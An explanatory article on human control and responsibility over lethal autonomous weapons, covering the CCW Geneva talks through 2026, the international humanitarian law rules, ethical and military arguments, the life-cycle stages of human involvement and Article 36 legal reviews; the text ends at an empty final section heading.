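# Human control and responsibility over lethal autonomous weapons in international discussions

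## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the Geneva talks

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets on its own once somebody has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They agree that people must stay responsible for what the weapons do, but disagree about what a person has to do, and when, for that responsibility to be real. Work on the design and programming might be enough, or somebody might have to judge each attack and be able to call it off.

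### From activation to strike

Weapons that fire without a person's final command have existed for decades, and the most common are defensive, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). A land mine is the crudest example. Once someone arms it, anything that meets its trigger condition sets it off.

The Phalanx, a rotary cannon with its own radar that the US Navy has used since 1980, defends ships against anti-ship missiles that have got past their other defences. The crew may have well under a minute to respond to a missile skimming the waves, which is too little time for a person to judge each shot, so they switch the gun to automatic when they expect an attack. The radar then searches the sky, and a computer calculates the speed and course of each object detected. If an object is fast enough and heading for the ship, the gun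 turns and fires. The radar measures how far the rounds miss by, and the computer corrects the aim until the object breaks up or no longer meets the firing criteria. A sailor can stop the gun, but no one selects the individual targets.

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, identifies two features that make these older weapons comparatively easy to oversee. The user is on the spot, sees when the situation changes and can adjust the weapon or switch it off. The weapon also has a fixed, simple target profile (the set of sensor features it treats as marking a target), which describes a munition in the sky. PAX attributes most of the legal and ethical concerns to changes in newer weapons, which move around more, recognise more complicated targets, rely on artificial intelligence or operate in swarms.

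A loitering munition lacks the first of the two features. It is a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area with a warhead on board and then dives into its target. Many models have a video link and an operator who picks the target. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, needs neither. Before launch, its crew programs in the area to search and the types of radar to look for. The munition circles the area, compares the signals it detects with the stored types and, on a match, dives onto the transmitter. Nobody at the launch site need know which radar it will hit or exactly when, and a convoy of refugees may have stopped beside the radar since the launch.

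A remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper can look much like an autonomous weapon from the ground. But its crew, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, watches the camera feed, chooses a particular target and releases the weapon. An autopilot may hold the aircraft on course, but the crew still makes these decisions. *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Consensus* distinguishes today's armed drones, which people fly from a distance, from autonomous ones, which it describes as needing no further human control after activation. The word "further" matters because somebody always made earlier decisions, if only where to launch the drone and which targets to load.

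### What an attacker has to decide under the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflict is fought, applies to every weapon, including new ones. Governments in the Geneva talks do not dispute this. Three of its rules matter most here. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out in detail, and their core also binds states outside the treaty as customary law.

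Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The person responsible for an attack must decide whether a particular person or object is a lawful target.

Proportionality prohibits an attack when the attacker's expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to judge whether the advantage of a particular strike, at that place and time, justifies the probable harm to civilians.

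The precautions in attack are to check the target as far as is feasible, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what the attacker believed. Somebody has to decide what more they can do to spare civilians and whether the attack should still go ahead.

The crew of a naval gun on the open sea can make most of these legal judgments when it switches the gun to automatic, because an incoming missile is a lawful target and there are usually few civilians nearby. The Harpy is a harder case. Distinction may cause little trouble, because the munition homes in on particular types of military radar, which are military objectives. Proportionality is more difficult because the radio seeker cannot detect civilians near the antenna. The crew has to estimate the danger to them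 before launch, knowing only roughly where and when the munition will strike. IHL does not plainly forbid this, but much of the debate among states is about whether an advance estimate is good enough, and for how long.

### The definition in the expert reports

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all CCW states, handles the subject. From 2024 to 2026 it worked through a "rolling text", a series of drafts by its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Delegates use the term "characterisation" of LAWS rather than "definition", to leave room for changes in any later treaty.

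In November 2024, the provisional text covered systems able to "identify and/or select" a target and engage it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress. By 18 December 2025, the text no longer included "and/or". GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of that date describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can do all three of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". Its notes say that a system still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, or if a particular use only injures people or damages objects. They add that states may later change the characterisation or exclude certain types of system.

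The version that the GGE adopted in September 2026, paragraph 25 of its final report, covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can perform the same three tasks and cause loss of life while no person operating the system intervenes. "Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", and the Chair told delegates that the new phrase conveys the same meaning. The lawyer Aurel Sari, who compared the drafts in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), thinks the change matters more than the Chair allowed. Sari's counter-example is a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. The new wording is looser. In a network where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and any of several launchers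 fires, the combination that makes up the weapon may change from strike to strike. Sari adds that states might then have to put equipment that is not a weapon through legal review, which checks whether international law would forbid a new weapon's use.

The reference to loss of life follows a long dispute over the word "lethal". The dispute appears in machine-made transcripts of the final session, which are not official records. On 31 August, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea proposed adding lethal force to the opening sentence. Panama objected that "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, and their property from attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in IHL, had already urged states not to narrow the draft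 paragraph, which ICRC (2026) considers the basis for all the later provisions. The opening sentence eventually included a reference to death, alongside a sub-paragraph on the effects of the system.

How the parts of the text relate to each other depends partly on a statement that the Chair read into the record on 4 September, shortly before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, his first point was that whether a system is a LAWS depends on what it can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function and had not adopted them. On this reading, a manufacturer could not take a gun out of the category by describing it as missile defence if the gun could also fire on a crewed aircraft.

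His second point concerned targets that people have chosen beforehand. A system still falls within the characterisation if people set a category or class of targets and the system itself determines which objects within it to attack. It falls outside if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. The Harpy, which is sent to look for any radar of a stored type, is clearly within the characterisation, while a missile that a pilot fires at one identified tank, and that steers itself to it, is clearly outside.

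Several delegations had worried about that exclusion in the debate of 31 August. Ireland called it a loophole because the operator's original assessment of the targets becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target in the group and not just the group. Others, including Spain, preferred the Chair's word order, and the Chair explained his own wording on the final day.

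His explanation narrows the loophole without closing it. Capability is a property of the machine, while personnel determine a group for a particular operation. A munition that could hunt a whole class of targets by itself, but that its crew has sent against one identified formation, fits awkwardly under both points. The Chair asked states to read the sentences together and consistently, without clarifying further. Only Türkiye spoke afterwards. It did not contest the reading, but stated for the record that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings.

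SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, noted that the rolling text's characterisation would not cover AI systems that only recommend targets to a person, even though some argue that these systems raise similar concerns. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza.

### How the CCW reaches decisions

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with protocols that each deal with one kind of weapon. Most states that want binding rules on LAWS want a new protocol. The treaty has 128 parties, which by custom decide by consensus. Consensus requires only that no party object, so a single government can block a text that all the others support.

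Drafting under the consensus rule largely means finding out what each delegation cannot accept. On 3 September 2026 the Chair dropped a whole paragraph. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, the Chair said the report was meant to record what 128 states could collectively agree to, not what each of them wanted.

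A consensus report is therefore a poor guide to what most governments think. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations by September 2026, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. If the CCW decided by vote, that might have been enough to start negotiations. Still, a sentence that Russia, the United States, China and Austria all allow into a report carries some weight, although each may interpret it differently.

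The main dates are these:

- **2014, 2015 and 2016.** CCW states hold three informal Meetings of Experts, which ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) lists in its account of the early debate.
- **2016 and 2017.** The Fifth Review Conference sets up the GGE, and the group first meets in November 2017.
- **2018 and 2019.** The GGE draws up guiding principles, including one on human responsibility, and adds another on human-machine interaction. The CCW states endorse the full set in November 2019.
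- **2020 to 2022.** The group fails to agree on a substantive report in time for the Sixth Review Conference of 2021, then adopts a short one in 2022.
- **May 2023.** A fuller report follows. As Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises it, states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and must not deploy systems that cannot comply with the law.
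- **November 2023.** CCW states instruct the GGE to draft the elements of an instrument by consensus, and leave open what kind of instrument it will be. The group spends 30 days in formal session on this between 2024 and 2026.
- **4 September 2026.** The GGE adopts its final report.
- **16 to 21 November 2026.** The Seventh Review Conference meets. It gives the GGE a further mandate for 2027 and 2028 but does not order treaty negotiations, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

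Press accounts sometimes date the September report to the 5th because delegates finished in the early hours of that Saturday. The Chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom in which a meeting runs past its deadline but keeps its official date. The November conference also overran, and the final decision came on the Saturday morning. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had blocked the agenda on the opening Monday.

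### The General Assembly track

Many states, impatient with consensus, have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution set up informal consultations, held in New York in May 2025 and open to every UN member, including the many that have never joined the CCW. In November 2025 the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, approved a follow-up resolution by 156 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States among those against.

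Supporters of the New York track hoped that it would put pressure on Geneva. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, and delegates repeated that appeal when the GGE's Chair briefed them on the margins of the First Committee, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. States that prefer the CCW respond that a treaty would achieve little without the countries that build the weapons. In a briefing under resolution 79/62 (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), the Chair stressed that the CCW's parties include all the major military powers, unlike those of some other weapons treaties. Russia went further at a preparatory meeting the week after the GGE's report, calling discussion in any other forum counterproductive. In the same statement, it said that each state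 should choose its own forms and methods of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

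## Why the expert reports insist on a human element

The GGE's 2019 report called human judgement essential if states are to use LAWS in line with international law, and governments that agree on little else have repeated the point since. Their legal, ethical and military reasons do not all support the same conclusion. The legal argument is about who must judge an attack, the ethical one is about whether a machine may select a person as a target at all, and the military one is about whether a weapon does what its commander wants.

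### Judgements that the law leaves to people

IHL places duties on states, armed groups and individuals. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that states are abstract entities, so only people can carry out their obligations. Some rules specify which people, such as the precautions in Additional Protocol I, which fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can do technical work, such as measuring a vehicle's speed or comparing its outline with a stored profile. But on the ICRC's reading, a person has to decide whether the vehicle is a lawful target, and whether the technical steps are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

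The stronger part of the argument is that some legal questions have no answer until somebody knows the circumstances. The claim that a person must answer legal questions is weaker support for a human element, because an engineer is also a person and might answer them in advance and write the answers into the software.

The proportionality rule illustrates why the expert reports insist on a human element. Suppose a munition is searching for a radar on the edge of a town. A sensor might count the people in the street, and software might estimate how many of them the explosion would kill. That estimate could be wrong, but it is at least a quantity. The military advantage is harder to assess. Destroying the radar may be worth a great deal an hour before an air raid and almost nothing once the commander has cancelled the raid, though the radar gives off the same signal both times. Even with perfect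 information about both, there is no common unit for civilian lives and military advantage. Whether the expected deaths are "excessive" is therefore a judgment on which reasonable commanders can disagree.

A commander could program the munition to break off its attack if it detects more than two people near the antenna. This limit would probably save lives, but it reflects the commander's judgement at launch of what destroying the radar was worth, and that judgement can go out of date. If the raid has since been cancelled, two deaths may be far too many, and a munition without a link to headquarters cannot be updated.

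There is also a long-standing dispute about whether to assess military advantage strike by strike or across an attack as a whole. Several states, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, assess it across the whole attack, and the ICRC accepts a version of this. If an attacker sends loitering munitions against several radars to break down an air-defence system, the attacker may judge each strike by what it adds to that aim. Strikes without such a connection need separate justification, and a radar's signal does not show whether the connection exists.

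Distinction raises similar problems when the target is a person. In an example from the same ICRC paper, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record much the same scene whatever the thief's motive, but IHL still protects the thief from attack if the aim is to sell the weapons for personal gain. If the theft is meant to help the enemy, it counts as direct participation in the fighting, and soldiers may attack the thief while it lasts.

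The case for a human element may depend partly on the law and partly on the limits of current technology. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argued that a ban based on the technology of the day made little sense because technology improves. It gave the example of the sensors that let self-driving cars avoid pedestrians. CNAS preferred to focus on the role of the human. Its point about improving technology has force against the example of the thief, since a future system might guess intentions better than a tired sentry does. It has much less force against the argument from proportionality, because better sensors would not establish how many civilian deaths destroying a radar is worth.

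The legal argument therefore makes a good case that a person who knows the circumstances must judge the attack, but not that they must do so at the moment of the strike. The ICRC itself accepts an assessment before activation if strict limits keep the range of possible strikes small.

### Dignity and the Martens clause

The ethical argument would still apply to a machine that got every legal classification right. The ICRC's 2018 ethics report, in an extract published by the Arms Control Association, names three concerns: the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of moral responsibility, and the loss of human dignity. When a weapon kills someone because a pattern of heat, shape and movement matched its target profile, nobody has considered whether that particular person should die. The programmer, the commander and the operator each contributed a little, and each can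 regard the death as somebody else's doing. The ICRC thought these concerns together might rule out weapons that target people, and might even limit weapons aimed at objects if their use endangers people.

One difficulty for the dignity argument is that people in war are already killed by others who never see them. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not consider each soldier in the trench, and it is not obvious that killing someone with a shell shows them more respect than killing them with an autonomous drone. A possible answer is that the gunners chose that place and moment because of what they believed about who was there, and could have held their fire. This answer is stronger against a munition that roams for hours than against one that somebody releases over a known trench two minutes before it strikes, which suggests that the loss of dignity is partly a matter of degree.

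A more practical version of the objection concerns bias. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in March 2026 that developers can reduce algorithmic bias but never eliminate it, so weapons that select people would reproduce racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people with lethal results. Pakistan warned in the GGE's 2025 debates that a system's design might make it discriminate, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. Soldiers have prejudices too, but each soldier's prejudice affects only that soldier's decisions, whereas a fault in a target profile is present in every weapon that uses it.

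Governments that want to give such concerns legal weight often turn to the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It provides that when no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The CCW's preamble contains a version of the clause. In the 2025 debates, Finland supported including it in the rolling text because ethical considerations are relevant to assessing these weapons. Sweden noted that versions of it appear in the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which bind every state in the group. Sweden also wanted the text to mention treaties and rules, because referring only to principles derived from custom understates modern IHL.

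The effect of including the Martens Clause in a text depends on how the clause is read. On a cautious reading, it means only that a weapon is not lawful just because no treaty prohibits it. On a bolder reading, humanity and public conscience can themselves make a weapon unlawful, but this requires some way of establishing what the public conscience dictates. Large majorities in the General Assembly are evidence of concern, but those states voted for talks and did not declare the weapons illegal. The Russian Foreign Ministry objected even to what it called a draft resolution's "unwarranted emphasis" on human rights and ethics.

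### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those designed or used to attack people directly. In its 2026 legal paper, it argues from IHL alone, without relying on ethics or the Martens clause, so a government that rejects the dignity argument still has to answer the legal one.

The paper is mainly concerned with fighters who are out of action because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. The law forbids attacking them, and a soldier can pass from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The law prescribes no single sign of surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor readings. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or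 move towards the enemy's line in search of help, and a system using a simple profile could mistake that movement for an advance.

The ICRC therefore concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. It adds that using them in swarms or on a large scale could breach the rule against denying quarter, which forbids a policy of leaving no survivors. Both claims leave room for exceptions. For example, activating a weapon in a fenced zone that civilians never enter would remove much of the danger to them, but it would not make an enemy soldier who surrendered there any safer.

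Land mines are the precedent. CCW states restricted them in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, requiring measures such as fencing and monitoring. Most states decided these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off, and banned them in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC also cites blinding lasers, which states prohibited before anyone fielded them, and argues that a ban works best at that stage because no army has to give up a weapon it relies on.

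The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) adds two reasons from outside the battlefield. Armed groups or criminals might acquire the weapons, and police forces might adopt them, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The paper proposes a paragraph banning LAWS that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have a target profile representing people.

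The GGE's draft report of July 2026 contained no such ban. The Chair had also dropped a provision from earlier versions of the rolling text that limited the targets of LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC said that the two omissions significantly undermined the draft, but urged states to preserve it as a basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly asked states to adopt the text as it stood or in a stronger form. JURIST reported that, after the November conference, Stop Killer Robots complained that the new mandate would delay a ban on anti-personnel systems.

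The proposed ban is awkward because it depends on a weapon's target profile rather than on who is killed. It would not cover a munition that targets tanks, even though the munition will kill their crews, who may be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC justifies this distinction by arguing that a tank is much more likely than a human figure to still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes.

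### What commanders want from a weapon

Armed forces have their own reasons for wanting control. A weapon that attacks a target its commander did not intend wastes ammunition, may reveal its unit's position and can kill friendly troops. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and its operators accepted the classification.

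The United States, which does not favor a treaty, makes the military argument for a human element in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). The key issue, according to the paper, is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That means reducing the risk of unintended engagements and letting personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

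A weapon's behaviour is harder to predict in war than peacetime testing suggests. An enemy may hack the weapon, feed it false signals or disguise its targets. Software that keeps learning after activation may apply force in circumstances its user never foresaw. Swarms can show emergent behaviour, which arises from many units reacting to each other and which a commander may be able to predict only as probabilities. The ICRC regards using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand or predict as equivalent to firing blind, which IHL prohibits, so there are both military and legal reasons to want predictable weapons. ICRC (2026), an advocacy paper from June, adds that non-deterministic AI, which may respond differently to the same input, makes the problem much worse.

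Unpredictability could also widen a war, and ICRC (2021) lists escalation among the dangers. Two rival navies might each set patrol boats to fire automatically on vessels that approach in certain ways. If one boat mistakes a turn for such an approach and fires, the other fires back, and both governments learn of the battle after it has begun. This scenario is inferred from how the weapons work, not from past incidents, but it requires no exotic technology.

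The military argument supports using reliable machines at least as much as having a person approve each strike. If the enemy is jamming radio links, a commander may get closer to the intended result with a well-tested munition that needs no link. This helps explain why a government can insist that weapons carry out commanders' intentions and still oppose new rules.

### The case that autonomy protects civilians

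Russia and the United States go further and argue that autonomy can improve compliance with the law. The American case began with United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which drew on existing military practice. United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) then listed five ways in which the technology could reduce risks to civilians:

- Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves.
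- Forces could have a better picture of where civilians and civilian objects are.
- Planners could estimate the effects of an operation more accurately.
- Automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets could make attacks faster and more precise.
- Forces could have less need to fire immediately in self-defence.

The last item is based on a familiar cause of civilian deaths. When a car fails to stop at a checkpoint, soldiers may shoot at it because they could be killed if they wait. An unmanned machine can wait, since its owner risks losing only the machine.

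Russia puts more weight on human weakness. The Russian Foreign Ministry says that suitable weapons can be much more effective than human operators and make errors less likely. Russian Federation, a 2025 submission to the UN, credits automation with keeping weapons selective and accurate in fast-changing combat, and finds no convincing reason for new bans. People who are frightened, exhausted or angry do misidentify targets, and some take revenge. But Russia's list of human factors includes the operator's ethical, religious or moral values as well as their mental and physical state, and those values may lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order or to spare someone the law would allow them to kill.

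*No New Rules Needed*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, connects these claims to Russia's legal position. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient if better sensors can reduce civilian harm and legal reviews screen out unlawful weapons.

This is a serious argument, and part of IHL supports it. If an autonomous munition would kill fewer civilians than the available alternatives, the duty to take precautions in the choice of weapons counts in its favour. According to the ICRC, the same duty may also require the attacker to choose a feasible alternative that would let someone intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm. Whether the duty supports using the autonomous munition depends on the facts of the particular attack.

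The American list also supports autonomous weapons less than its length suggests, because only one item, the automation of target selection and engagement, requires handing the choice of target to a machine. A self-destruct mechanism, a better map of civilians and a better forecast of damage would all help a human operator who chooses every target, and the operator of a remotely piloted machine can hold fire at a checkpoint. Militaries have automated selection and engagement mostly in defensive guns, missiles and radar-hunting munitions, generally in places with few civilians and often under supervision, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen in a city.

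The more fundamental reply is that a weapon can hit an object precisely and still hit it unlawfully. The ICRC's August paper gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a military objective while it carries the troops. Afterwards it is a civilian object again, and a munition could still hit it without any technical error. Better sensors might detect that the soldiers have got off, but the bus's appearance may not reveal whether the enemy is sending it to collect more.

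The reply is weaker for objects that are military by nature. A warship does not switch between military and civilian use, so identifying it correctly answers most of the question of distinction, and the case for precision is strongest here. An attack on a warship in a crowded port still raises the question of proportionality.

### What both camps accept

Both sides can draw on the eleven guiding principles of 2019. The principles affirm that IHL applies to these weapons, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) note in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the GGE adopted the principles without prejudging whether a treaty should follow. The United States stresses in *Group of Governmental Experts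 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) that principle (h) also recognises that the technology can help to uphold IHL. A government can accept principle (h) without agreeing to let machines decide what the law permits.

States expressed both positions at the preparatory meeting of September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia said that each state should choose its own methods of human control, and called such control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL. It also spoke of the "big advantages" of LAWS. Shortly afterwards, Austria said that humans must always remain in control and asked for a protocol to distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

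## Where people act on a weapon, from design to review after use

Many people influence what an autonomous weapon does before anyone activates it. Suppose a loitering munition that recognises vehicles by camera dives on a bus because its software has classified the bus as an army truck. The engineers may have trained the software on too few pictures of buses, or the testers may have tried the munition only on an empty range. The commander may have sent the munition somewhere with far more civilian traffic than the testers expected. The GGE's reports therefore treat human involvement as spanning a weapon's whole life cycle. The group first agreed on a list of stages in 2018.

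### The six stages of the 2018 scheme

The list appears in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which the group adopted by consensus. It grew out of the "sunrise slide", a diagram of the points where people and machines meet, by the Chair at the time, Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The slide had four phases, from research and development to "use and abort". Some delegations wanted to add the policy and purchasing decisions that come before research, as well as an evaluation after use, and the adopted list includes both.

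The stage names and numbers below come from the report, and its annex describes some of the people involved. The records and errors are illustrative, and most concern the munition that recognises vehicles.

| Stage | Who acts, and what they decide | Record | What can go wrong | Who could catch it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Political direction before development | Ministers and senior officers decide whether they want such a weapon and for which tasks | Policy directives, budgets, requirements | They ask for a weapon that searches for hours without a radio link | Lawyers and testers who find no lawful way to use it |
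| 1. Research and development | Software developers and engineers choose sensors, training data and the operator's controls | Design files, code, data sets | The training pictures include few local buses | Testers who try the weapon on such buses |
| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Testers and lawyers decide whether it performs well enough, and under what conditions | Test reports, legal opinions | All the trials take place in clear weather on an empty range | Commanders who read the report and keep to the tested conditions |
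| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | Commanders decide where it goes and who may operate it | Orders, training records | A unit takes it to a city for which nobody tested it | An operator, if the weapon allows intervention |
| 4. Use and abort | Commanders and operators decide whether to launch and whether to call off the attack | System logs, video, radio traffic | A bus drives into the area after the link fails | Nobody in time for this strike |
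| 5. Assessment after use | Investigators and commanders establish what happened and whether to change or withdraw the weapon | Investigation reports | Missing logs leave the cause unknown | Lawyers and ministers who next review the weapon |

People could catch most of these errors at a later stage, but they have less time to do so as the strike approaches. Testers have months to discover that a munition confuses buses with army trucks. An operator watching a video feed may have seconds, and an operator without a feed cannot discover it.

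Early decisions also determine what people can do in later stages. According to the annex, delegations said that the hardware and software must allow an operator to exercise control, through suitable instruments and through procedures in the program that accept human input. If the engineers leave out an abort function, even a well-trained operator won't have one. A SIPRI briefing listed on the UNODA page for the 2026 session describes procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with the weapon. A ministry can insist on an abort function or a detailed log before it signs the contract. Adding either afterwards will probably cost a good deal more.

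In 2018, some delegations warned against relying on a "silver bullet" such as the "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack. They argued that spreading control over several stages does not dilute responsibility, because people are accountable at every stage. This is true if somebody signs for the decisions at each stage and leaves a record, but less convincing if the engineers assumed that the testers would find any faults and the testers assumed that nobody would use the weapon in a city.

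The annex also describes an artillery system for use against tanks. Its crew chooses a target area and fires, and nobody can intervene once the system's two munitions are released. Each munition scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, and either fires a metal slug at a target it detects or destroys itself. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The presenter argued that, because it was precise, it endangered a smaller area than an ordinary explosive shell would. At the same session, delegations discussed a mine-clearing system whose missions could be aborted by an operator aboard a mother ship. A government that considers an abort function indispensable has to explain what was wrong with the two legal reviews, or why searching an area 200 metres across is different from searching a whole valley.

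### What the guiding principles leave open

The 2019 guiding principles do not fix a stage at which people must act on a weapon. Under the principle on human responsibility, states should consider that responsibility "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system". Under the principle on human-machine interaction, the interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages, and the amount needed depends on factors such as the surroundings and the weapon's capabilities. According to Digital Watch, the group's 2019 report likewise concluded that people can exercise responsibility in various ways across the life cycle.

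The word "various" is broad enough that nearly everyone can accept these principles, from governments that want a person to approve every strike to those that would leave most of the human work to designers and planners. The principles don't identify any stage as required, or explain whether more work at one stage can make up for less at another.

The measures in the 2018 report have similar qualifications. States were to arrange independent ethics reviews and certification "where feasible and appropriate", and human responsibility "could extend to" intervening in a weapon's operation. The report's language is firmest on accountability, which people must retain at all times, and on the review of new and significantly modified weapons.

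Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* reports that after the inconclusive talks of 2020 and 2021, the Chair again offered the life-cycle formula as a possible basis for consensus. The 2023 report was more specific. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle and train operators adequately, and they should limit targets, duration and scope. These provisions give commanders and instructors specific tasks, but they leave open whether good training and tight limits would be enough if nobody could stop the weapon.

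Governments were still using this latitude in 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom warned that too narrow a focus on responsibility "at a single point in the lifecycle" would miss other important forms of governance and control. Israel listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation as ways to exercise human judgement without continuous supervision. Both positions are compatible with the 2019 principles, so the principles cannot be used to determine whether human involvement in the early stages is enough.

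### What a legal review has to establish

Of the measures taken during a weapon's life cycle, legal review has the clearest basis in existing law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances" by the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The duty covers states that buy weapons as well as those that make them, so a buyer cannot rely on the exporter's review alone.

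In a typical review, lawyers first check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They then consider whether the weapon inevitably causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge it by its normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused. The outcome may be approval, rejection or approval with conditions, such as allowing the navy to use the weapon only on the open sea.

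Legal review is harder for an autonomous weapon. The person holding a rifle has to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, so lawyers reviewing the rifle need not ask whether it can. If software selects the target, they need to know how often and in what conditions it makes mistakes, which they can learn only from testing. Delegations recognised in 2018 that reviews needed legal, technical and other expertise. According to the United Nations report, Knut Dörmann, then the ICRC's chief legal officer, told the group that states had difficulty deciding when a system needs a review, which criteria to apply, how to organise the process and what to do about uncertainty.

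Article 36 does not prescribe how states should review weapons, and states publish few of their reviews. In 2018, some delegations feared that international verification of reviews could interfere in a state's national affairs. The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS therefore only encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. Other governments usually have to trust that a review took place and was thorough.

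More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on them. Membership does not reliably show whether a state reviews its weapons. The United States has done so as a matter of policy since the 1970s. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the group on 2 September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none.

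The difference in membership shaped the drafting. In December 2025 the rolling text said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, in addition to their existing legal obligations. By September 2026 it said that they "must", but only in accordance with each state's obligations under the applicable law. Türkiye still objected on 3 September because the draft borrowed the phrase about study, development, acquisition or adoption from a treaty it had not joined. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the United States asked to delete "must" and India asked to insert "existing" before "obligations". Panama replied that the reference to applicable law already addressed the problem.

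On the final day, 4 September, Türkiye said that the reviews in what had become paragraph 37 follow each state's own obligations, and that accepting "must" did not mean accepting a rule of customary law, according to the United Nations transcript. On this reading, "must" requires less of Türkiye than the weaker "should" did, because "should" recommended reviews to every state, while "must" only restates existing obligations and adds nothing for a state that denies having one.

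### Weapons that change after approval

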